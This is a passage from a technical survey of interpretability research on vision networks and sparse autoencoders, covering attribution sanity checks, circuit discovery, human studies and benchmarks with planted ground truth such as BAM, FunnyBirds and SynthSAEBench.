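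*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Passing them is clearly not sufficient, since random dots can pass. It is necessary only if the randomization changes what the network computes and the similarity measure can detect a change in the map. Under those conditions, a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned.

### Recovering a hidden rule from an MNIST network

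Reverse engineering aims to explain the procedure a network follows, not just which pixels matter. In February 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper set a challenge to test whether anyone could do this. Casper invented a rule that labelled about half of all MNIST images 0 and the rest 1, then trained a small convolutional network on those labels. The network reached 96% accuracy on test images. Entrants received the network and had to work out the rule and provide evidence of how the network applied it.

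In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule and tested their explanation by intervening on the network and by causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces parts of a network's activity with activity from other images that, according to the explanation, should have the same effect. If the explanation is right, the network's answers shouldn't change.

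The problem was solvable partly because the answer was a short rule that a person had written and the network had learned well, and Casper could confirm a correct solution. The network was also small enough that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's whole analysis runs on an ordinary computer with about 13 GB of memory and no graphics card. The digits probably helped too, because they are centred and similar in size. Averaging all the images with one label gives a recognisable shape, whereas averaging a thousand photographs of dogs gives a blur.

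Casper's other challenge used a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network chose its answers but didn't find Casper's rule. In the part of *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* on this network, they argue that the rule can't feasibly be found because the network never learned it. Casper accepted this solution with some reservations, as *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* records.

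People labeled ImageNet by looking at the photographs, so there is no hidden rule to recover, and nobody can write a few lines of pseudocode that identify a golden retriever. Researchers would have to check a proposed explanation against the network alone. Success on the MNIST challenge shows that they can recover a simple rule from a small network that has learned it, but not that most networks contain such a rule.

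Later competitions have also used problems with some form of known answer. In a contest that ended in March 2024, entrants had to rediscover triggers planted in an image classifier, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* still offers reverse-engineering problems in 2026, but on toy models with tasks such as finding the largest number in a list.

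### Circuits in larger vision transformers

Researchers can look for circuits in networks trained on photographs because a circuit doesn't require a short rule. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. They looked for connections instead of units. They treated each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) and each fully connected block as one part of the network.

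For each class, the researchers took 128 photographs and made a copy of each with the object removed and the gap filled with plausible background. They then went through the connections one at a time, replacing the original signal with the signal from the copy. If the class score hardly changed, they left the connection out of the circuit. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their class almost perfectly. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

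These circuits look far simpler than the ones Zhang found in DeiT-III, which typically had about 11,000 nodes. Much of the difference comes from what counts as a part. Under the rules Żukowska and colleagues used, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has about 2,000 connections, so a tenth is about 200. But a single connection can lead to a block with thousands of units. A circuit at this level shows where information travels, but not what happens to it inside each part.

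The design also focuses the analysis on the object. The background is nearly the same in the original and the copy, so connections that carry information about it make little difference and drop out. This helps show how a network recognises an airplane's wings, but it would hide any reliance on blue sky.

The circuits were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different images, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 connections each would therefore share between 150 and about 178. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network contains several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, so a search finds one of many possible circuits.

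Related classes also shared connections. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with those for revolvers or tench, a type of fish. The revolver circuit was closest to those for other guns. This overlap is evidence against a separate module for each class, since the corgis seem to share much of their processing, though it agrees with the earlier finding that networks tend to group classes that look alike.

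An intervention provides the best evidence that the circuits matter. Writing a word across a picture can trick OpenCLIP into naming the word instead of the object. The researchers found circuits for this effect and suppressed the signals that writing produced in them. With large text, the proportion of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text around the border, the intervention reduced ordinary accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. The researchers had chosen the strength of the intervention to cut attacks by 90%, so the change in ordinary accuracy is more informative than the drop in attacks. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

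### Circuits that survive a change of images

A circuit might reflect the particular photographs used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few examples. They randomly delete about 60% of the photographs of a class, search for a circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a channel only if they are confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it.

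This comes with a guarantee about how many photographs someone could add, remove or replace without changing which channels qualify:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of searches and p is the probability of deleting a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph, with 99.9% confidence. Higher deletion rates can give stronger guarantees, but they leave fewer images for each search.

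The researchers tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a large convolutional network. They switched off every channel outside a circuit and measured how often the remaining network recognised images of that class. The table gives the best accuracy across circuit sizes. They derived all the circuits from ordinary ImageNet photographs, including the circuits they tested on other datasets.

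| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred or otherwise corrupted) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because classifiers get them wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, certified circuits used about 34% of the channels and ordinary circuits used 70%. When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again using the unusual images, the certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than the ordinary circuits did. The exception was the ImageNet-O image set, where overlap varied greatly between classes for both methods.

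But a circuit that faithfully described the network should make the same mistakes. These circuits classify 94% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 7% for the full network, so they are doing something different. Switching off channels that support other classes makes the circuit's own class a more likely answer, and the score counts only images of that class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The accuracy that Żukowska and colleagues report has a similar weakness because it also covers only the target class. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how often it mislabels them as its own class.

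Anani and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing misleading cues. For instance, the channels discarded from the circuit for digital watches mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. Discarding them may make the circuit a better watch detector, but not necessarily a better explanation of the original network, which may well use wrists to recognise watches.

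### What people can understand

To understand a circuit, people also have to interpret its parts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understood the features of six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad collections of images, with or without captions, so that others can adapt them to many tasks.

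The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to each model's answer. Participants saw one artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps showing where the feature was active.

In one experiment, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. A click scored 50 if it landed on a spot with average activity and 100 if it landed on the strongest spot. In the other experiment, participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers used a separate model to measure how well each description fitted the images, and checked whether different people's descriptions agreed. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

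| Model | Training | Locating the feature (chance 50) | Fit of description (chance 0.19) | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

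The fair comparison for the four foundation models is ViT-B, which is about the same size. They scored 6 to 15 points lower than ViT-B on locating features; ViT-B was 36 points above chance and DINOv2 was 21. All four also did worse on descriptions, though the gaps were smaller in absolute terms. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

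Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the models classified images, divided them into labelled regions or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for labelling regions. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong positive link than against a trade-off.

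The concentration of a feature's activity was a better predictor. Models whose features responded to small regions were easier to understand, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than DINOv2 on all three.

The choice of images may have favoured the supervised models. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers selected features by their importance for naming ImageNet classes. Foundation models learn about a wider range of things, so their features might be easier to recognise in other pictures. The heatmaps, which are attribution maps, could also be wrong, but scoring the clicks with a different mapping method gave broadly the same ranking.

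This study also corrects an older test, in which people saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly and then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones that gave almost no information about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out one of the answers. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points against 23.

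### From images to tables

A method can also fail when the data aren't images. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied variational autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a few numbers (ten in this study) and then reconstruct it. They trained five types on one image dataset and four tables of data on incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine. They used three random starts for each combination, which gave 75 networks.

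The researchers changed one group of inputs at a time, such as a person's financial details, and measured which of the ten numbers responded. Their modularity score is 1 if each number responds to only one group and 0 if each responds equally to all groups. The average score was 0.125 for images and 0.092 for tables.

The abstract describes modularity on tables as about 50% lower, but these averages differ by only about 26%. One type of network, the β-VAE, was more modular on tables. The scores are also low everywhere. Across all 75 networks, the average was 0.099 with meaningful groups of inputs and 0.080 with random ones, so most of the score doesn't depend on finding the right groups.

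The clearest failure involved the β-VAE, which puts extra pressure on the network to compress its input. The researchers measured how much the reconstruction changed when they varied each of the ten numbers. On images, the effect was 0.133 for the β-VAE and 0.168 for the standard type. On the income table, it was 0.0003 and 0.078, a 260-fold difference, and the β-VAE's reconstruction error was twice as high as the standard type's. Someone who had chosen the β-VAE because it worked on images would have had almost nothing to interpret, because its numbers barely influenced its output.

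We can't tell from this comparison whether the switch from images to tables caused the difference in modularity. The only image dataset was dSprites, a synthetic collection of simple white shapes. Their form, size, rotation and position vary independently, whereas the columns of a real table, such as age, education and occupation, are often correlated. Béna and Goodman found that correlated digits reduced specialization even when all the data were images, so correlation alone might explain some of the difference. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about images are limited to dSprites.

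### Harder images, larger models and other kinds of data

Moving from an MNIST classifier to an ImageNet transformer changes both the images and the model, and each change affects interpretation methods differently. If a method stops working, this comparison can't show which change was responsible.

Harder images can make a test of attribution maps more informative. When a picture contains two objects, the map has to show which one the network uses, and a map that only traces outlines can't do that. A good-looking map of a single digit is therefore almost no evidence that the method will work on photographs. But harder images also make reverse engineering more difficult, because they lack the short rule that made the MNIST challenge solvable.

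Larger models are harder to analyze even if the images stay the same. The number of possible connections between attention heads grows with the square of the number of heads per layer and the square of the number of layers, so doubling both gives 16 times as many. Żukowska and colleagues compromised by letting all the heads in a layer share one input point, which reduces this number. Anani and colleagues can prove mathematically that a circuit keeps working under small changes to an image, but a similar compromise isn't yet available for their method, which handles only small models and datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

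*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably produce explanation maps that locate the object better. Colin and colleagues found large differences between models of about the same size tested on the same photographs, so a method that works on a supervised transformer needs a new test on a foundation model, even if the images and model size are the same.

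What counts as a part can depend on the kind of data. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. Success on MNIST or ImageNet therefore wouldn't show whether a method works on tables. To find out why a method fails on tables, one could train the same autoencoders on images with correlated features and on tables with independent columns. If modularity depended on the correlations, the results on simple images might carry over to some tables.

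## How can a test be built so that the right answer is known?

A plausible explanation of a network can be wrong, so researchers test their methods on cases where the right answer is known. In some tests, they have planted the answer, as objects in photographs, concepts in pairs of images, directions in artificial activations or circuits in networks. In another, they measured the effect of every connection in one small network.

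### Pasting objects into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark made by pasting cut-out objects into photographs of places. Yang and Kim combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene and made 1,000 images of each combination. Each image has two possible labels, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest". They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

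The researchers didn't know exactly how much the dog's pixels mattered to either network, but expected them to matter far more to the one that names objects. They checked by taking the objects out again. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution map that highlights the dog as the reason for the answer "bamboo forest" is therefore misleading.

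They scored attribution methods in three ways:

- The contrast score is the average attribution on the object in the object network, minus the average in the scene network.
- The second score is how often the scene network's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the patch of scenery it covers. Random regions score about 50%.
- For the third, the researchers adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it hardly changed any of the network's outputs. They then counted how often the attribution in that region changed by less than 10%.

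GradCAM was among the best methods on all three. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but had low contrast. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the useless dog much more attribution than the scenery it replaced. Two of these methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, multiply by pixel values and so tend to pick up anything clearly visible.

The researchers also varied how useful the dog was for recognising the scene. When it appeared only in bamboo forests, a network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. When it appeared in all ten kinds of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. GradCAM's attribution to the dog followed this change closely, while guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog even when it mattered little. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same insensitivity with a quite different test, in which they randomised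 the network's weights.

BAM tests only for false alarms, so a method could score well on it and still miss pixels that matter. The pasted objects also have no natural relation to their surroundings. In ordinary photographs, a network may use a boat to recognise a harbour, and nobody knows in advance how much it relies on the boat.

### Letting a question choose the object

The same picture can have different right answers when it is paired with different questions. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated pictures of three to ten geometric solids on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What colour is the small metal sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that writes the questions records which objects they concern, so the researchers could mark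 the exact pixels of those objects.

The dataset has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that can involve counting, comparison or position. Relevance mass accuracy measures how much of a map's total attribution falls on the marked objects, and relevance rank accuracy measures whether the highest-ranked pixels fall there. Neither score requires a map to cover the whole object, since a network may need only part of it.

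Arras and colleagues argue that questions make a more selective test than ordinary classification. A classifier processes an image in much the same way whichever class is being explained, and the classes separate only in the final layer, so the maps for two classes may look alike. A question changes the activity in the hidden layers, so a good map should highlight a different object when the question changes. The researchers compared ten methods on this test, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

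The test also leaves the pictures intact. Many other tests blank out pixels and measure how the output changes, but a network may behave strangely on damaged images because it wasn't trained on any.

However, the marked pixels show what the question is about, and the network may also use other pixels. To find the small metal sphere, it might reasonably check the other objects and rule them out. A map that correctly showed this would score lower. The marked pixels are therefore the right answer only if the network solves the task in the intended way.

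### Removing parts of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what a network uses by removing parts of the object. Its dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of computer-drawn birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of parts, chosen from 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which gives 2,592 possible combinations.

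The birds are drawings, so the researchers can render the same scene again without a part such as the beak. They also removed random bird parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as correct during training.

Suppose a network identifies a bird's species, and we want to test an attribution map of that decision. We first remove each part of the bird in turn and record how far the score for that species falls. We then add up the map's attribution within each part.

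| Part | Score without it | Drop | True rank | Share of attribution | Rank in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 7 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| Wings | 8 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| Tail | 9.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 25% | 2 |
| Feet | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 5 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 4 |

The two rankings differ by two places for the beak and one place for each other part. The squares of these differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is:

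1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.6

Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so this map's correctness score is (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. They then average the scores over the test images. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

They also check whether the map finds all the parts that matter. If a part counts as important when it receives at least 15% of the attribution, this map marks the wings, tail and beak. The network should still recognise the species from those parts alone, and its answer should change when they are removed. Another score penalises maps that mark parts or background objects with almost no effect on the answer, because otherwise a map that highlighted everything could pass.

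Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method and found that correctness was the weakest point overall. The table shows correctness for four methods, including RISE, which covers random areas of the image.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
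| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Gradient × input ranked the parts barely better than chance. Even the best score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The results also depended heavily on the network. In another test, the researchers requested maps for two other species, each of which shared a different pair of parts with the bird, and checked whether each map favoured the right pair. GradCAM scored 0.93 on VGG-16 but 0.48 on the vision transformer, which is about chance level.

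ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by matching patches of the image to patches from training images, had the lowest correctness score, 0.24. Only 510 of 1,000 matches involved the same body part in both images. More than a quarter of the patches in the test images didn't touch any of the five parts.

The map isn't always the cause of poor correctness. Removing one part at a time works best if the network treats the parts separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one may hardly change the score, even though the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may not treat parts separately, and that a map with one number per part may be too simple to describe it.

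The cartoon birds in FunnyBirds are less varied than photographs. The researchers tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. They still recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

### Changing one concept in a photograph

Attribution tests check whether a method finds the right place in an image, but a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the right concepts, so testing one requires images whose concepts are known. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier datasets that partly meet this need. One consists of collages of distinct objects, and an autoencoder does well if each kind of object has a feature that becomes active when the object is present. Klotz and colleagues consider the collages too visually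 simple to test large autoencoders properly. The other, called SUB, contains realistic pictures of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a differently coloured part. But it doesn't show the same bird before and after the change, so any difference between two pictures could have other causes.

Klotz and colleagues made their own image pairs by editing photographs with an image generator. In synCUB, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted, while the bird's pose and background stay the same. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a busy scene. The final datasets contain 2,933 pairs for synCUB and 2,534 for synCOCO.

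Before using the pairs, they match the autoencoder's features to concepts that people have annotated in ordinary photographs. Suppose 80 photographs show a striped belly, and one feature is active on 50 photographs, including 40 of those 80. Its F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, is twice the number of correct activations divided by the number of photographs where the feature is active plus the number that show the concept. Here that is (2 × 40) ÷ (50 + 80), or about 0.62. A second feature might add 30 of the remaining striped bellies and 5 new mistakes. Together they score (2 × 70) ÷ (85 + 80), or about 0.85. Allowing up to three features per concept consistently gave better matches than allowing one, which makes sense if autoencoders often split a concept across several features.

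A feature could match "striped" because it responds to something that accompanies stripes, such as the type of branch on which striped birds perch. The edited pairs test for this. Suppose the researchers change a solid belly to a striped one in 100 photographs. The features matched to "striped" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.55. The features matched to "solid" switch on in 10 and off in 50, a net change of −0.40. Klotz and colleagues' TAPAScore is the first change minus the second, which here is 0.95 out of a possible 2.

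With random activations or autoencoders with untrained weights, the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero and the matching score dropped clearly. Some existing measures failed this check. One, which averages how similar the images that activate each feature are, barely changed. Another, which compares which images lie close together before and after the autoencoder, was higher for the untrained version than for the trained ones.

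The pairs also showed that some apparently good matches were coincidental. On the bird photographs, TopK autoencoders matched the annotations better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the autoencoders tested on synCOCO, matching scores based on several features had almost no correlation with the TAPAScore. Agreement with labels on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor substitute for changing the concept and measuring the effect.

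Realistic edits make the right answer less certain, because researchers can't be sure that an edit changes only what they intended. In synCOCO, an automatic check approved 2,504 edits, but people rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still visible. In synCUB, Klotz and colleagues checked by hand only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged, and estimate that up to about 10% of the others may be faulty.

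The test is also limited by its concept list, which records what people name in a bird and may not match how the vision model represents it. If the model encodes "patterned underside" as a single concept, an autoencoder that recovered this perfectly would score badly on "striped belly" and "spotted breast". As a partial check, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's own activations. These did much better than any of the autoencoders, so the information was present in the activations, but the autoencoders failed to separate it into individual features.

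### Planting directions in artificial activations

Researchers can avoid doubts about the concept list by creating the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions and make each activation vector by adding together a few of them, picked at random. An autoencoder receives only the vectors and must recover the directions. The test uses no images or text, so the results are relevant to autoencoders for both vision and language models.

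Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of features and set them to use the right number at once. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would usually count as fairly good, but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200, where a direction counts as recovered if a feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

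In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations without finding the true directions because the same vector can be described in many ways. A walker can reach the same place by going 3 km east and 4 km north, or by going 5 km diagonally, which uses one direction instead of two. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are many such alternatives, and we can't tell from the training error which one produced the data.

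Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where the true directions are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. On an automated test of interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72. They conclude that such tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

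This is a useful warning, but one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, which lets them turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it by turning this far. Good scores for this baseline could therefore partly reflect real learning.

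### A larger and more lifelike version

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and gave them some of the structure that real concepts seem to have. Many directions form trees, so a direction standing for "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. Directions that share a parent are never active together. Other directions tend to be active together, and some are active much more often than others. On average, 34 are active at once.

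The standard test uses autoencoders with 4,096 features, far fewer than the number of planted directions, because researchers expect real models to also have far more directions than an autoencoder has features. One score pairs each feature with a different planted direction and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Another uses F1 to measure whether each feature is active at the right times.

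The best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple supervised classifiers, trained separately on each of the 4,096 most common directions, averaged 0.974. The activations were built from straight directions, so the autoencoders' failures can't be due to concepts having a more complicated shape.

Reconstruction quality was again a poor measure of whether an autoencoder had found the true directions. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between directions, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but learned worse features. The researchers could separate these effects only because they knew the true directions and controlled the overlap.

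Both synthetic studies show that explained variance can be high when recovery is poor. They don't give a single estimate of how well autoencoders work, because they used different measures and random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768. The amount recovered also depends on the data the researchers chose to generate.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Known directions also let researchers check the scores they use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders in language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench activations and added three deliberately damaged ones, with random weights or shuffled directions. Chanin also built an oracle as a positive control, which a good test should rank first. Its features are the 4,096 most common planted directions,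 and they switch on exactly when they should.

One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It then removes the features tied to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears. When the test removed ten features, the standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When it removed 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between test score and the true quality of the directions.

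Another test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing features harms the classifier for one concept more than the classifiers for related concepts. At the standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few of the autoencoder's features, did much better, with correlations reaching 0.87 on some tasks. But it distinguishes poorly between good autoencoders. With 16 features, almost all the trained autoencoders detected single planted directions with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

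These results could depend on the artificial data, but Chanin also found problems with the same two tests on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features removed, both tests gave autoencoders lower scores as training went on. Unless training makes autoencoders worse, the tests are measuring something other than quality. Finding problems on both artificial data and a real model makes the case against these tests much stronger than either finding would alone.

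### Planting a circuit or measuring every connection

For circuits, the right answer is a mechanism inside the network. Tracr (2023) turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what every part does. InterpBench (2024) provides small transformers trained to carry out a circuit that researchers specified. Because these weights come from training, they should look more natural than Tracr's. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) covers language models whose circuits nobody designed and scores proposed circuits by their faithfulness. This is more realistic, but there is no known circuit to compare the proposed ones with.

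Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, instead measured the effect of every connection in a network small enough to make this possible. The network, flyvis, models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Anatomy determined which of its 64 cell types connect to which, and training on video set the strengths of those connections. Its about 1.5 million connections between neurons fall into 604 classes that each share one strength, so a researcher can remove each class in turn.

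Dhawan did this in ten trained copies of the network and measured how much each removal changed the motion the network reported. The results served as the right answer for testing two fast methods that estimate importance from gradients, integrated gradients and edge attribution patching. Edge attribution patching uses the slope of the output at the network's normal operating point to predict what removing a connection would do.

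The right answer depended on whether a connection's signal was replaced with zero, with its average over other videos, or with the signal it carries during a different motion. The table compares edge attribution patching with the measured effects. The third column gives the rank correlation across all connections, and the fourth gives the share of the 20 most important connections that the method placed in its top 20.

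| Replacement assumed by the method | Replacement used in the measurement | Rank correlation | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 50% |
| Zero | Average over other videos | 0.13 | 49% |
| Average over other videos | Average over other videos | 0.87 | 66% |

With the wrong assumption, the method still found about half of the most important connections, but its overall ranking was nearly useless. Someone who saw only the second row might have rejected a method that works well when it is set up for the kind of removal the test uses.

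Measuring each connection's effect separately also didn't reveal the circuit. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the others to zero, and checked whether the network still reported the right motion on at least six of eight video clips. Even when connections were ranked by their measured effects, the network typically needed 320 of the 604 to pass. Connections can substitute for one another or matter only in combination, and testing just the pairs would take 182,106 more removals.

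When Dhawan instead replaced the missing signals with their averages over the same clip, the search found much smaller circuits, typically with only four or five connections, because the averages carried information about the motion into the network. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, but only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output.

The right answer also differed between copies of the network. Dhawan searched all 50 released copies for a small set of cell types that preserved the tuning of the motion-detecting cells. The search succeeded in 25, and the sets it found varied. Measuring a network exhaustively avoids the artificiality of a planted circuit, but it describes one trained network at a time and is practical only for small networks. Flyvis estimates motion and has a layout copied from a fly, so it isn't a close stand-in for an image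 classifier.

### Does planted structure resemble what training produces?

A method could do well on planted structure and fail on a trained network, or the reverse, because the two may differ in ways nobody has thought of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so they can't know how to set either in their data. Some concepts may also not be straight directions.

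They reply that the benchmark is a minimum standard. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, which is exactly true in the synthetic data. An autoencoder that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. Yang and Kim defend the use of pasted objects similarly, arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

This reply justifies rejecting a method that fails, but not trusting one that passes. It also holds only if the artificial test is easier in every way that matters, which isn't always true. A black background can make an attribution map look less sensitive to the network than it would on a photograph. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used, but only about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Their autoencoders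 may therefore have been subject to more interference than they would be in a real model.

A better defence is to check whether the artificial test reproduces what researchers see in real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found several patterns that match. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, had the best features in the synthetic data even though they reconstructed it poorly, and they also do well on language models despite poor reconstruction. Such matches make it less likely that the results are peculiar to the planted structure, though they don't prove that the structure is right.

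Researchers can also vary the structure they plant. Matryoshka autoencoders stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the depth of the trees and how common the directions were. The spurious correlation removal score was much less stable, and its correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the synthetic model. Testing only one version could therefore have made the score look excellent or useless. A conclusion that holds across many kinds of planted structure is more likely to hold for the structure that training produces, even if its exact form is unknown.

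None of these tests builds modules into a vision network and then scores whether a method can find them. Béna and Goodman's two-digit network comes close, but their measures relied on already knowing the boundary between its modules, so the experiment didn't test whether a clustering method could find them.

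## What properties would a harder benchmark need?

A better benchmark would use images with known parts, then check whether a method can find the network components that process them. The table lists nine properties it would need, the failure that each one prevents, and a finding that shows that risk.

| Property | Failure it prevents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known subtasks that are all necessary | Finding no modules because the task has no parts | Nobody has a list of the parts of a handwritten 7 |
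| An adjustable link between subtasks, from shared to independent | Mistaking a quirk of one dataset for a general result | Béna and Goodman found less specialization when two digits were correlated |
| No shortcuts | High accuracy from a network that ignores one part | Networks ignored vehicle photographs when a digit gave the same answer |
| Limited capacity, which researchers vary | Blaming the task when the network had too much room or too little | Small modules specialized more, but networks too small for their task shared more weights |
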